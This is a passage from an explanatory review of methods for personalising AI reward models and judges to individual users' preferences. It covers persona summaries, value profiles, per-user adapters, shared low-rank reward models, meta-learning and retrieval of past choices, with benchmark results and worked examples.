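Of the personas written by Llama 3.3 70B, 56.1% matched the right person's statement, compared with 50.2% for the 8B model and 26.5% for the 3B model. For the two larger models, random pairings matched 46% to 47% of the time, because many people want clear and accurate answers and a persona that mentions both will match most of them. The 70B model's lead over chance was statistically significant, so its personas contain some information about the individual, but the lead was only about nine or ten points.

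Ryan and colleagues also print the personas that ten models wrote for one randomly selected PRISM user, who had asked about a kale salad, a television series about a football club, and organised religion. Most describe someone who likes helpful, informative and practical answers, but they differ on points that would change a prediction. Llama 3.1 8B's persona describes someone who prefers usefulness to elaborate detail, while Llama 3.2 3B's describes someone who leans towards comprehensive discussion. All ten models saw the same person's choices, so the persona depends partly on how the model interprets them.

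Some of the summary's content may not come from the user's choices. The instructions that the program found for Llama 3.3 70B tell the model to reflect the user's need for interactive responses, liking for contemporary approaches and motivation to create positive change, whoever the user is. Gemini 2.5 Pro's persona for the kale-salad user includes all three.

### How much of the history a summary keeps

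In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much predictive information remains when a model turns a person's past ratings into text. One model, the encoder, reads the ratings and writes a value profile, which is a list of values and beliefs the person may hold. A second model, the decoder, uses the profile to predict how the same person rated other items. The researchers trained separate decoders that received a profile, demographics, the past ratings themselves, or nothing about the person, and tested them all on people who were not in the training data.

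The measure is the drop in the decoder's average error when it receives the extra information:

usable information = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, V)

Y is the person's rating, X is the item and V is the information about the person. H is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the decoder gave to the rating the person chose. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.8 gives 0.22 nats.

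On OpinionQA, a set of American survey answers, the average error was 0.987 nats with no information about the person. It fell to 0.829 with up to 32 of their past answers, and to 0.870 with a profile written from past answers. The answers reduced the error by 0.158 nats and the profile by 0.117, or 74% as much.

| Ratings | Demographics (nats) | Profile (nats) | Past ratings (nats) | Share kept by the profile |
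|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey opinions (OpinionQA) | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| Toxic conversations | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| Moral judgements (ValuePrism) | none available | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |

Profiles kept over 70% on all four large datasets. The 94% is for ValuePrism, where each "rater" is a single value, right or duty rather than a person, so a sentence can describe it almost completely. For real people, the range is 71% to 76%.

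The result also depends on which model writes the profile. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the profiles in the table. Profiles written by Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, kept 43% of the information on survey opinions and 18% on hate speech. On toxic conversations, predictions were worse with these profiles than with no information about the person.

Demographics were useful only for the survey. Political ideology alone contributed 0.091 nats there, while sex, income and education contributed 0.002 each. Adding all the demographics to the profile gave 0.158 nats, as much as the past answers did. Demographics contributed almost nothing for judgements of hate speech and toxicity.

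Sorensen and colleagues also checked whether the predictions depended on the meaning of the profiles. They gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted ratings, and asked it which ratings went with which profile. Gemini matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. In one case, one profile stressed the collective good and the other individual liberty, and the decoder predicted almost opposite ratings for choosing not to get a vaccine.

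These findings may not carry over to choices between chatbot answers, which don't show the person's view as directly as ratings do. Sorensen and colleagues included PRISM, which covers such choices, but it has few ratings per person and the results were very noisy. The profiles appeared to hold 220% of the information in the past choices. A profile can't contain more information than the choices it summarizes, although a decoder may find it easier to use. The 70% figure is likewise a share of what this decoder could extract from past ratings, which may contain more information.

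### What a summary may lose

Some of the loss is deliberate, because Sorensen and colleagues instructed the encoder to write general beliefs that could apply to other situations and to avoid details specific to one question. This makes a profile useful in more situations but removes the kind of detail that retrieval keeps.

A written summary probably also loses information about degree. One profile for the hate-speech data includes the phrase "Profanity tolerance", but a judge can't tell from that how much profanity is too much. Past ratings on both sides of that limit would show roughly where it is. In *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression*, short summaries did as well as retrieval at predicting categories but not at predicting numbers such as star ratings, which fits this explanation.

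A written summary may also lose a person's writing style. One of Sorensen and colleagues' smaller datasets includes the reasons people wrote for their ratings. Past examples helped a decoder predict the text of new reasons, but profiles didn't help significantly. Some people began every reason with the same phrase, and some always wrote briefly. A list of values wouldn't record these habits. The dataset was small, so the decoder may also have had too little training.

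A profile may describe a type of person better than an individual. Sorensen and colleagues replaced the personal profiles with eight shared ones and assigned each person to the best fit. The shared profiles predicted about as well as the personal ones on survey opinions and toxic conversations. Individual details mattered more on hate speech, where the shared profiles kept only 46% of the information, compared with 76% for the personal ones.

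### Training the writer on its predictions

Prompted models write plausible-sounding summaries, but these summaries may not help predict what the person will prefer. Several methods therefore use reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the summaries, rewarding it when a summary leads to a correct prediction.

*RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to summarize records of 50 books, films or places that a person had reviewed. A larger model read only the summary and picked the person's next item from four options. Training rewarded the small model when that pick was correct and when the summary was short. The trained summaries were 74% shorter than the full histories and gave 12.4% better predictions. They also beat the untrained model's summaries on 16 of 19 tests with new tasks or datasets. The gain over the full history suggests that a good summary can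 remove noise as well as save space. However, choosing a film is a different task from choosing between two answers to one question.

In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to preferences between answers. They train the summary writer and a reward model together. The reward model learns to score answers using the summary, and the writer is rewarded when those scores predict preferences accurately. The project page, *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)*, reports a 25% improvement over the best earlier personalised reward model. When GPT-4o was given the summaries without further training, its answers won 72% of comparisons with its default answers, which is good evidence that the summaries contain information other models can use.

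Rewarding prediction can also distort a summary. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward based on the predicted probability of the right label led the summary writer to concentrate on the user's activities and neglect other sources. A few decisive facts raised the probability most, so the writer left out subtler ones. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) addresses the related problem of summaries that help now but are a poor basis for later updates. It also rewards a summary for how well its updated version predicts later choices. *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (2026) tests the current persona at each interaction and revises it in response to its errors.

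### When tastes depend on the situation

The main objection to a single summary is that people want different things in different situations. Ana may want frankness from a doctor and tact in a birthday toast. A summary that says she likes plain speaking will then mislead the judge about the toast. *PrefDisco* (2025) applies this idea in a benchmark where each simulated person keeps the same personality, but only some of their preferences apply to any one problem.

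Zhang and colleagues found evidence for the objection in *EpiPersona*. When conversations didn't resemble a person's history, prediction accuracy was 14 to 18 points lower for SynthesizeMe and another persona method than when they did, and 4 points lower for the method Zhang and colleagues proposed. This weakens the case for summaries, because a description of stable traits should help most on unfamiliar topics. But they didn't report the same comparison for retrieval, whose accuracy may fall just as much when the history contains nothing similar.

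One reply is to write a new summary for each prompt, so that the judge receives a description of what Ana wants from a toast, based on her history and the request. Zhang and colleagues tried this by giving a model the stable persona and the new conversation, and asking it to describe the person's preferences in that situation. This did not improve accuracy on PRISM, which was 57.1%, compared with 57.5% for the stable persona alone. Their full method reached 59.4%. It also writes a description for each conversation, but it trains the model that writes it and represents the person with learned vectors instead of a text persona, so prompting alone was apparently not enough. The personas that *P-GenRM* writes for each prompt did beat SynthesizeMe's fixed ones, but *P-GenRM* can also use criteria that users state themselves, so the comparison may not isolate the benefit of rewriting.

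Writing a summary for every prompt also means new work for each question, and the person no longer has one stable text to read. As a compromise, *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026) writes a set of candidate personas from the history in advance. It learns which one suits each new request by asking the user to choose between answers written with different personas. To ask fewer questions, it starts from the personas that worked for similar earlier requests, so it uses similarity to choose a description of the person, whereas retrieval uses it to choose examples.

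## Training parameters for each user

Retrieval and summaries both reach the judge through its prompt, so the judge works from a few examples or a short description. Training can use the person's whole history without lengthening the prompt. It adjusts some of a model's parameters until the model reproduces the person's past choices. These parameters can also capture patterns that nobody has put into words. For example, Ana may dislike answers that begin by restating her question. She may never have noticed this herself, and a model writing her persona could easily miss it.

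Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, give an example from LaMP's film-tagging task. One user often chose the tag "based on a book". Retrieval returned past films that did not closely match the new one, and the model chose the wrong tag. A model trained on the user's full history chose the right one. The useful information was how often the user had chosen the tag, which a few similar entries may not show.

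They also tested histories containing only the 100 past items least similar to the new question. On LaMP's citation task, accuracy with one retrieved item fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, which was worse than using no history (65.9%). The trained model stayed at 68.3%. Ana's frank medical answer, which retrieval missed, is a similar case.

### A separate adapter for each person

Retraining a whole language model for each user would mean adjusting billions of numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adjusts far fewer. Most of a model's parameters are in large matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

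W_u = W + B_u A_u

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B_u is 4,096 by 8 and A_u is 8 by 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. Training changes only A_u and B_u. The user's adapter is the set of these small matrices, which a developer can add to the shared model when that user asks something and remove afterwards.

Tan and colleagues call their method OPPU, for "One PEFT Per User." PEFT is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of techniques that includes LoRA. OPPU first trains a shared adapter on other people's data to learn the task, and makes it part of the base model. It then trains a separate adapter on each user's own history. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to UserAdapter, a 2021 method that learned one short vector per user and left the rest of the model unchanged.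 *Aplaud* (2026) still describes OPPU as the leading method with a separate model for each user.

OPPU worked best when combined with retrieved items and a written profile. On the citation task, its adapter alone reached 68.3% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for four retrieved items and 75.6% for a written profile. The profile, the adapter and one retrieved item together reached 79.7%, so the adapter added something that the text in the prompt did not provide. On its own, the adapter was less accurate than four retrieved items at choosing citations, news categories and film tags, but better at predicting star ratings.

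These tests favoured adapters, because Tan and colleagues chose the 100 users with the longest histories for each task. The average history length ranged from 56 items for film tags to 960 for product ratings. When they sampled less active users, OPPU with retrieval still did best, but its lead was smaller, which fits Salemi and Zamani's results. Different users' adapters were also fairly similar, with cosine similarities of about 0.4 to 0.7, so each adapter may have partly learned the task rather than the user's preferences.

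### Why 5 to 15 choices are too few

None of these users resembles the typical person in PersonalRewardBench, who has about 5 preference pairs to learn from in the Arena part and 15 in the PRISM part. A preference pair also contains less information than a film tag or a paper title.

An adapter with tens of thousands of numbers can reproduce Ana's 15 choices in countless ways, which predict different next choices. The model can then overfit, learning chance details of her record along with her taste. *PLUME* (2026) reports that separately trained adapters often overfit because users' data vary so much in amount and quality, and *Aplaud* lists the same problem as unsolved. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls overfitting inevitable when a system trains a user's parameters from scratch on so little feedback.

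Reducing the adapter to a single number would not fully solve the problem, because people's choices are noisy. Suppose Ana prefers the shorter answer 73% of the time, and every pair in her record offers a short answer and a long one. With 5 pairs, there is about a one in eight chance that she picked the long answer more often. With 15 pairs, the chance is about 3%. Real pairs also differ in tone, detail and content, so each one gives less evidence about length than this example assumes.

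Most methods for preference pairs therefore learn nearly everything from many people and leave only a little to learn about each individual.

### Shared reward models with a few numbers per person

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use one of the simplest designs. The name stands for low-rank reward modeling. The system learns a small set of base reward functions that everyone shares, and each person has a weight for each function:

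r_u(x, y) = Σ_b w_ub r_b(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r_b is the b-th base function, and w_ub is user u's weight on it. Σ_b means the sum over all the base functions. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

Suppose there are two base functions, one that gives high scores to brief answers and one that gives high scores to playful ones. Ana's weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and Ben's are 0.25 and 0.75.

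| Answer | Brevity | Playfulness | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity: three plain sentences | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Gravity: story about a bear | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Tax: short list of steps | 3 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Tax: comic dialogue | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

For the gravity question, Ana's gap is +2 and Ben's is −2, the same gaps that a pooled reward model averaged to zero. The same weights predict that on a new subject, taxes, Ana will choose the list of steps 73% of the time and Ben 27%. The system doesn't need a past choice about tax from either of them, because it learned from other people how to score brevity and playfulness in any answer.

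Training fits the base functions and all the training users' weights together, so that the formula makes the users' recorded choices as probable as possible. In Bose and colleagues' experiments, each base function is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent an answer. For a new user, the system keeps the base functions fixed and fits only the weights. With two base functions, it has to learn only one number, because the second weight is 1 minus the first. The base functions are unlabelled and may not correspond to tastes a person would recognise.

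*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses the ideal point model, an older idea from psychology. Each answer has a position in a space, and a person tends to prefer whichever of two answers is closer to their ideal point. PAL builds each person's ideal point as a weighted mixture of a few prototypes learned from all users. Imagine a line from plain to playful, with one prototype at 0 and another at 10. If Ana's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, her ideal point is at 1, so she should prefer an answer at 2 to one at 8. A new user again needs only weights, and before their first choice the system can use the average of everyone else's weights. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point also depends on the prompt, so one person can want different things in different situations. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

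Variational preference learning, or VPL, computes the person's numbers instead of fitting them. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder, a network that reads a few of a person's choices and produces a user vector z. A shared reward model then scores each answer with z as an extra input. The encoder doesn't commit to one vector. It produces a probability distribution over possible vectors, and training maximises:

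E[log P(choice | answers, z)] − KL(q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z))

The first term is higher when vectors drawn from the distribution q lead to accurate predictions. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q differs from a standard starting distribution p. Subtracting it makes the encoder less likely to overfit to a few choices. A wide q indicates that the person's preferences are still uncertain, and Poddar and colleagues use this uncertainty to choose the most informative questions to ask.

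VPL needs no further training for a new user, only one pass through the encoder. But Bose and colleagues found that extra examples from a new user improved VPL very little, because the user vector hardly changed. PAL had the same problem to a lesser degree, while LoRe kept improving.

### Tastes the shared model can't represent

Sharing base functions between users limits which tastes a model can represent. If Ana rejected the story only because she dislikes talking animals, and no base function distinguishes animal stories from others, no weights can express her reason. An adapter could in principle learn it, but not from a handful of choices.

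*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves a related result for models that combine shared features with a vector for each user. Learning is efficient only if the training users' vectors together cover every direction of taste that could change which answer is best. If nobody in the training data cared either way about talking animals, the system could not learn that feature from their choices, even though it matters to Ana. A larger population doesn't help unless it is also more varied. The proof assumes that the formula is correct and that each user's favourite answer beats the next best by a clear margin, but real users' preferences are often close.

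Bose and colleagues tested LoRe partly on PersonalLLM's simulated users, and it predicted their choices much better than VPL and PAL did. But those users choose by a weighted mixture of ten reward models, which is exactly the structure LoRe assumes, so the test shows that LoRe can recover such a structure when it exists. On real users from PRISM, Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe did much better than a model with no personal component, while Cai and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than such a model.

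### Training a model to adapt

Meta-learning is another way to handle users with few recorded choices. The model trains on many such users, and for each one it receives some of their choices and has to predict the rest.

*Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) applies it to a transformer, the type of network behind language models. This transformer is separate from the language model and takes embeddings as input instead of text. Each training step picks a group of people and randomly splits the group's recorded preferences into two parts. The transformer receives the first part with its ratings and predicts the ratings in the second. After training on many groups, it can use examples of a new group's preferences to predict the group's other preferences, without any change to its parameters.

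GPO resembles a judge with demonstrations in its prompt, but it is trained for this one task. Zhao and colleagues removed the position information that transformers normally use, so the order of the examples doesn't affect the prediction. Embeddings keep each example short, though they may lose wording details that a judge could read in the original text. Zhao and colleagues designed GPO mainly for groups, such as Americans of one income level or the people of one country, and tested it on survey answers. Later work on chatbot preferences treats each person as a group of one.

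Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling keeps LoRe's weighted sum but learns a good starting point for the weights. For each user, the system starts from shared weights w₀ and takes a step that reduces the error on a few of that user's choices:

w_u = w₀ − α ∇L_u(w₀)

L_u is the error on those choices, ∇L_u is the direction in which it rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Training then measures how well the adapted weights w_u predict the same user's other choices, and adjusts both w₀ and the base functions to reduce that error. One step from the resulting starting point should then improve predictions. Training gives more weight to users whose choices the model still predicts badly after the step, because it could otherwise produce a model that works poorly for people with unusual tastes.

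Cai and colleagues tested the learned starting point by training each user's weights independently instead. Accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.8% to 63.1%, below the 64.3% of a model with no personal component. So learning even a couple of weights per user from scratch can make predictions worse than not personalizing at all. However, on PRISM the method took only one step per user, with α set at 0.001. Unless the base scores are large, such a step barely changes the weights, so some of the method's advantage may come from better base functions for everyone.

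### EpiPersona's codebook of traits

Zhang and colleagues designed *EpiPersona* to separate lasting traits from the circumstances of one conversation. Like SynthesizeMe, it assumes that each past choice has a reason behind it, but it stores the reason as a vector rather than a sentence. A language model reads the conversation, both answers and the choice, along with an instruction to find the stable preference behind the choice. The system uses the model's internal representation instead of asking for written reasoning.

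A further layer compresses these vectors, and the system replaces each result with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors that all users share. For example, if the codebook contained (1, 0) and (0, 1), a vector of (0.9, 0.2) would become (1, 0). The codebook has 256 entries for PRISM and 64 for Arena. This replacement discards small differences, some of which come from the topic or from chance, and lets two people with similar reasons get the same entry. Ana's choice of a frank medical answer and another person's choice of a blunt book review could therefore contribute to the same trait.

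Training can fail if nearly every vector is assigned to the same few codebook entries. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a term that encourages use of the whole codebook. Without it, the system often used less than 25% of a 128-entry codebook.

The system then combines the person's codebook entries with the current conversation in one of two ways. EpiPersona-A writes a short description of what the person probably wants in this situation, including their values, preferred style and aim, and passes it to an ordinary judge. Zhang and colleagues trained it on descriptions written by a much larger model that had seen which answer the user chose. EpiPersona-B scores each answer directly, without writing a description.

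Removing the codebook lowered EpiPersona-A's accuracy on PRISM by 1.8 points, so the codebook appears to help, though the margins of error overlap. It is less clear whether its entries represent personality traits. Some users came to share entries during training, so the codebook does group people, but this doesn't show what the people in a group have in common. A shared entry could stand for a value such as efficiency, or for a habit such as choosing answers with lists.

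### P-GenRM's scoring rules

*P-GenRM* represents each person's preferences in text. For each new prompt, the model receives three of the person's past choices, picked at random. It writes a persona, uses it to write a list of weighted scoring rules, and scores both answers against them. Zhang and colleagues show two of these lists for the same PRISM user. For a request for music, the rules gave 30 points to helpful, specific suggestions and 20 to accuracy. For a question about moral responsibility, they gave 25 to accuracy and nuance, and added 15 for engaging with philosophical ideas.

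Training has three stages:

1. The model imitates examples of this whole process written by OpenAI's o3, a stronger model that also received preferences the users had stated. Zhang and colleagues filtered the examples before training on them.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for giving the chosen answer the higher score. It adds a smaller reward when another model judges that the reasoning covers the person's stated preferences, which P-GenRM itself has to infer from their choices.
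3. The training data include more and more difficult pairs, and only the final result earns a reward.

A persona inferred from three choices may be wrong, so P-GenRM can repeat the process and average the scores. It can also borrow from other people. Zhang and colleagues sort users into 50 clusters by their inferred preferences. The system finds the most similar users in the person's cluster and scores the two answers again from each one's history. The final score adds two averages:

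score = average over m attempts for this person + average over n similar users

The best setting tested was m = 16 and n = 8. Scores from similar users alone were much less accurate than scores from the person's own history. Doubling the number of similar users to 16 also lowered accuracy, from 75.9% to 72.6% on Arena. The formula weights its two averages equally whatever the value of n, so accuracy probably fell because the additional users resembled the person less.

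Adding more of the person's own history didn't always help either. On Arena, accuracy rose steeply from one past choice to three but was no higher with four. Three choices may be enough to suggest which broad set of rules suits someone, but they can hardly reveal every pattern in their taste. P-GenRM therefore lacks the expected benefit of training, which was that the model would learn from a person's entire history.

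### How much of each method belongs to one person

| Method | What belongs to one person | What a new person requires |
|---|---|---|
| OPPU | An adapter | Training the adapter |
| LoRe | Weights on base reward functions | Fitting the weights |
| PAL | Weights on prototypes | Fitting the weights |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Weights on base reward functions | One small step from the shared weights |
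| VPL | A vector computed from past choices | One pass through the encoder |
| EpiPersona | A list of codebook entries | One pass through the encoder |
| GPO | Past choices, as embeddings | Nothing beyond the choices |
| P-GenRM | Three past choices, as text | Nothing beyond the choices |

Only OPPU comes close to training one model per person, and even its adapters are added to a shared model already trained on the task. LoRe, PAL and Meta Reward Modeling fit a few numbers for each person. The other four use the same trained parameters for everyone and change only the input, as retrieval and summaries do. They differ from an ordinary prompted judge mainly because they were trained on other people's preferences.

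### A reward model fitted to the whole population

That practice makes it harder to interpret their results. A model trained on thousands of choices by PRISM participants learns what they tend to like, whether or not it learns anything about Ana. The natural comparison is therefore an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same participants' pooled choices. It receives no information about the person, so it gives a response the same score for Ana as for Ben.

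A non-personalised model is nevertheless a strong baseline. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang and colleagues trained one on PersonalRewardBench's data before it was filtered. It beat GPO, VPL and PAL by 5 to 10 points on the filtered pairs when all used the same 8-billion-parameter base model. Cai and colleagues found that most personalised methods improved on such a model only slightly, if at all.

The benchmark kept only pairs on which five generic judges disagreed, but people may still agree on those pairs. PRISM's participants may share tastes that the judges lack, and a model trained on the participants' choices can learn these. It also has far more evidence, because it estimates one set of preferences from everyone's choices instead of a separate set for each person from about 15 choices.

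The advantage depends on having enough data. In *EpiPersona*, a pooled Bradley-Terry model did slightly worse than VPL. That comparison used the benchmark's own split, which has only about 300 Arena training pairs, and that may have been too few to learn the population's taste well.

A personalised method that outperforms a generic judge may have learned about the population, the person or both. Researchers can show that it has learned about the person only if it also outperforms a single model trained on the same people's pooled choices.

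## Whether similarity finds the useful examples

*P-GenRM* and *PERSONAJUDGE* both pick a person's past choices at random. Searching for the most similar choices is worthwhile only if they predict the next choice better than the rest of the history does. Ana's medical choice, which a search by topic ranked last, shows why the most similar choices might not predict better.

### Tastes that change with the subject

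*EXACT* provides the most direct evidence for searching by topic. Its system chooses from 42 attributes, such as "Concise", "Empathetic" and "Utilitarian". For each past choice, it searches for the three attributes that, when added to the prompt, most raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It adds the best attribute at each step, which takes 123 trials instead of the 11,480 needed to test every set of three. For a new prompt, the system finds the most similar past prompt and reuses its three attributes.

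The main test compared retrieval with using a single set of attributes for all of a person's prompts. The people had chosen between summaries of Reddit posts. Across three models, accuracy was 61% to 66% with retrieval and 54% to 57% with the single set. However, a prediction counted as correct if the attributes shifted the model towards the chosen summary, even if the model still favoured the rejected one. Each run covered only ten people.

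Three case studies suggest that the search made only coarse distinctions. One person had eight distinct stored prompts, but ten new prompts retrieved only two of them. For two other people, each with ten stored prompts, the search again returned only two. *EXACT* treats the retrieved prompts as different modes of one person's taste, but the same pattern would appear if the embeddings of those two prompts happened to lie close to most others.

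The paper also gives a mathematical argument. An average over a person's whole history mixes subjects, so it can be wrong for each one however long the history grows. Using only choices on the same subject removes this error, but leaves fewer choices to average. Suppose Ana has 12 past choices, six about business and six about family. Each gives a noisy reading of how much detail she wants, with a variance of 1, and her true tastes on the two subjects differ by d. The expected squared errors for a business question are:

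all 12 choices: (d/2)² + 1/12

the 6 business choices: 1/6

If d = 2, selecting by subject is much better, with an error of 0.17 compared with 1.08 for the other method. If d = 0, selecting by subject is worse, with an error of 0.17 compared with 0.08. The two methods have equal errors when d is about 0.58.

The proof in *EXACT* shows that a search can identify the right topic when topics are far enough apart, but it assumes that a person's preferences are consistent within each topic. One of the paper's examples suggests that they may not be. The same person preferred a longer summary of a post about a casual relationship and a shorter summary of a post about a father's visit. An embedding model might well place these two posts close together, since both are about personal relationships.

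### Preferences that depend on the context

In *CUPID*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) built 756 histories for simulated users whose preferences depend on a particular person, place, tool or activity. One simulated researcher wants to focus on classical methods when writing with Dr Chen but on computational methods when writing with Dr Park. Each history contains eight earlier conversations, in which the user gradually reveals preferences by criticising the model's drafts. The model then reads a new request and must infer which preference applies.

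The researchers scored the models from 0 to 100 on how completely and precisely they described the preference. With all eight conversations in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 55.8, the highest of the ten models. Its score rose to 76.3 when the prompt included only the conversations that shared the relevant preference. The other models gained 18 to 30 points. Kim and colleagues inspected 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86% relied on a preference from the wrong context.

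All ten models are well behind current ones, but gains this large suggest that choosing the right examples can matter a great deal. They don't show that similarity would choose those examples, because Kim and colleagues selected the conversations using the correct answer, which a working system wouldn't have. Requests about papers with Dr Chen and Dr Park could have nearly identical embeddings even though the user wants opposite things in the two cases. A third of the histories include a conflicting preference from another context, and another third include an older, opposite preference from the same context.

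In *EpiPersona*, Zhang and colleagues also found, using data from real people, that persona methods did much better on conversations that resembled the person's history. This suggests that past choices are more informative about similar questions, but unfamiliar questions may also be harder for a generic judge. The analysis also compares different questions, so it doesn't show whether the most similar records would predict the answer to the same question better than the least similar ones.

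LaMP's citation task came closer to testing this. Using the most similar entry scored nine points higher than using a random one, but citations depend unusually heavily on topic.

### Useful records on other subjects

*Jetriever* (2026) tests cases in which the useful past exchange shares almost no vocabulary with the new question. For example, a user who once mentioned having asthma asks for help choosing a family pet. Each of the 125 tasks hides one such exchange among 240 others. A standard embedding model ranked the right exchange in its top five in 3 tasks, and word matching did so in 6. Picking five exchanges at random would find the right one in 2.6 tasks on average (125 × 5/241), so the embedding model did about as well as chance.

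*LUCid* (2026) reports a similar failure. When the relevant information came from conversations on other subjects, the best system's top five results included any of it for only about 3% of the hardest questions.

The cases in these benchmarks were chosen to be hard for similarity search, so they don't show how common such cases are. The benchmarks also test whether a system can find facts about a person, which are easier to define than useful past choices. But they pose the same difficulty as Ana's medical choice.

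### Training the search on its results

A system can instead learn which records help. Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024), in *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, were the first to try this for personalisation. Nobody had labelled the useful records, so they put one record at a time into the prompt and measured how well the language model performed the task.

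They used these measurements in two ways. One version rewards the search model when the record it picks leads to a better result than the record it would have picked before training:

reward = score with the new record − score with the original record

The other version tries each of the 16 most similar records and trains the search model to rank them by the scores they produce.

On LaMP's citation task, similarity search gave 63.6% accuracy and selecting the most recent entries gave 62.2%. The two trained versions gave 65.5% and 66.8%. On film tags, neither trained version beat similarity search. For star ratings, recent entries gave a slightly smaller average error than similar ones. The citation histories averaged 84 entries and the rating histories 185, so short histories can't explain why similarity had so little advantage over recency.

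These methods train the search on one record at a time, but a record's value can depend on which others are in the prompt. *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* illustrates the problem with a user who wants relaxing films for Friday night. A similarity search picks a record that mentions "Friday night" but shows a taste for suspense. A record about unwinding would help more, but adding one about comedies for young children to it could make the result worse, because it introduces a requirement that doesn't apply that night.

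Kweon and colleagues deal with redundant examples by choosing demonstrations that together cover the topics of the new question. This method still probably wouldn't select Ana's medical choice, since a question about a friend's business plan doesn't involve medicine.

The *Contextual Bandits* paper introduces a method called PURPLE. A contextual bandit is a learning problem in which a system sees a situation, takes an action and finds out how good that action was, without seeing what the alternatives would have produced. Here the situation is the new question and the history, and the action is to choose an ordered list of records. Training works as follows:

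1. Similarity search picks 20 candidate records.
2. A small network reads the question and the candidates, compares the records with one another, and gives each a score between 0 and 1.
3. The system draws 32 lists at random, favouring records with high scores.
4. For each list, a language model calculates the probability of the answer the person really gave. The logarithm of this probability is the reward.
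5. The system adjusts the network to make lists with above-average rewards more likely.

After training, the system simply takes the five records with the highest scores. The random draws in step 3 follow the Plackett-Luce formula, which fills the list one position at a time:

P(list) = f₁/S × f₂/(S − f₁) × f₃/(S − f₁ − f₂) × …

Here f₁ and f₂ are the scores of the first and second records in the list, and S is the sum of all the candidates' scores. Suppose Ana's medical choice scores 0.6, the market stall 0.3 and the business-plan template 0.1. The chance of drawing the medical choice and then the market stall is 0.6/1 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.45. The chance of drawing the market stall and then the template is 0.3/1 × 0.1/0.7, or about 0.04.

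PURPLE usually beat similarity search, but not by much:

| Model | Citations: similarity | Citations: PURPLE | Film tags: similarity | Film tags: PURPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini (3.8B) | 64.6% | 66.0% | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.5% | 59.2% | 47.2% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.2% | 72.2% | 56.6% | 57.0% |

Some of these gains are about as large as the variation between runs. On citations with the 70B model, PURPLE did worse than a method that used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to rank the records by relevance (73.8%). Judging relevance better may therefore help as much as training on results. In a separate test on 250 rewritten tweets, human raters thought PURPLE's version matched the user's style better in 57.2% of comparisons with another ranking method.

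Removing the step that compares the records with one another lowered Phi-4-Mini's accuracy on citations from 66.2% to 61.3%, below the result for plain similarity search. On tweets, removing it made almost no difference.

PURPLE's reward would be easy to adapt to preference pairs by using the probability that the judge assigns to the answer the person chose. But none of the paper's nine tasks involves predicting a choice between two chatbot answers, and the researchers trained a separate selector for each task. PURPLE also still relies on similarity search to pick the first 20 candidates. In a long history, Ana's medical choice might not be among them, and PURPLE could not then select it.

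Changing the search query could help. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) argues that searching with the user's question alone often leads to superficial personalisation. It trains a model to decide when to search, what to look for and how to use the results. This improved personalised question answering by an average of 8.8% to 12% over earlier methods. Given Ana's question about her friend, such a model might identify giving bad news as the difficulty and search for earlier choices that involved it.

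### Irrelevant records can change the answer

A poor search might do little harm if the judge could ignore the examples that don't apply. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested whether language models can do this. They gave models a user's question and one or more stored preferences, and asked whether each preference should have no effect, some effect or a decisive effect on the answer. The prompt told the models to consider whether the preferences applied.

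| | Ignored one irrelevant preference | Right about each of several preferences | Right about all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 93% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 39% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 49% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 39% | 2% |

The models' usual mistake was to use a preference that didn't matter, and they rarely overlooked one that did. Feng and colleagues found the same kind of mistake among a commercial assistant's failures, so the preferences the researchers invented aren't the only cause. All four models are older than the current generation, which may be better at ignoring irrelevant preferences.

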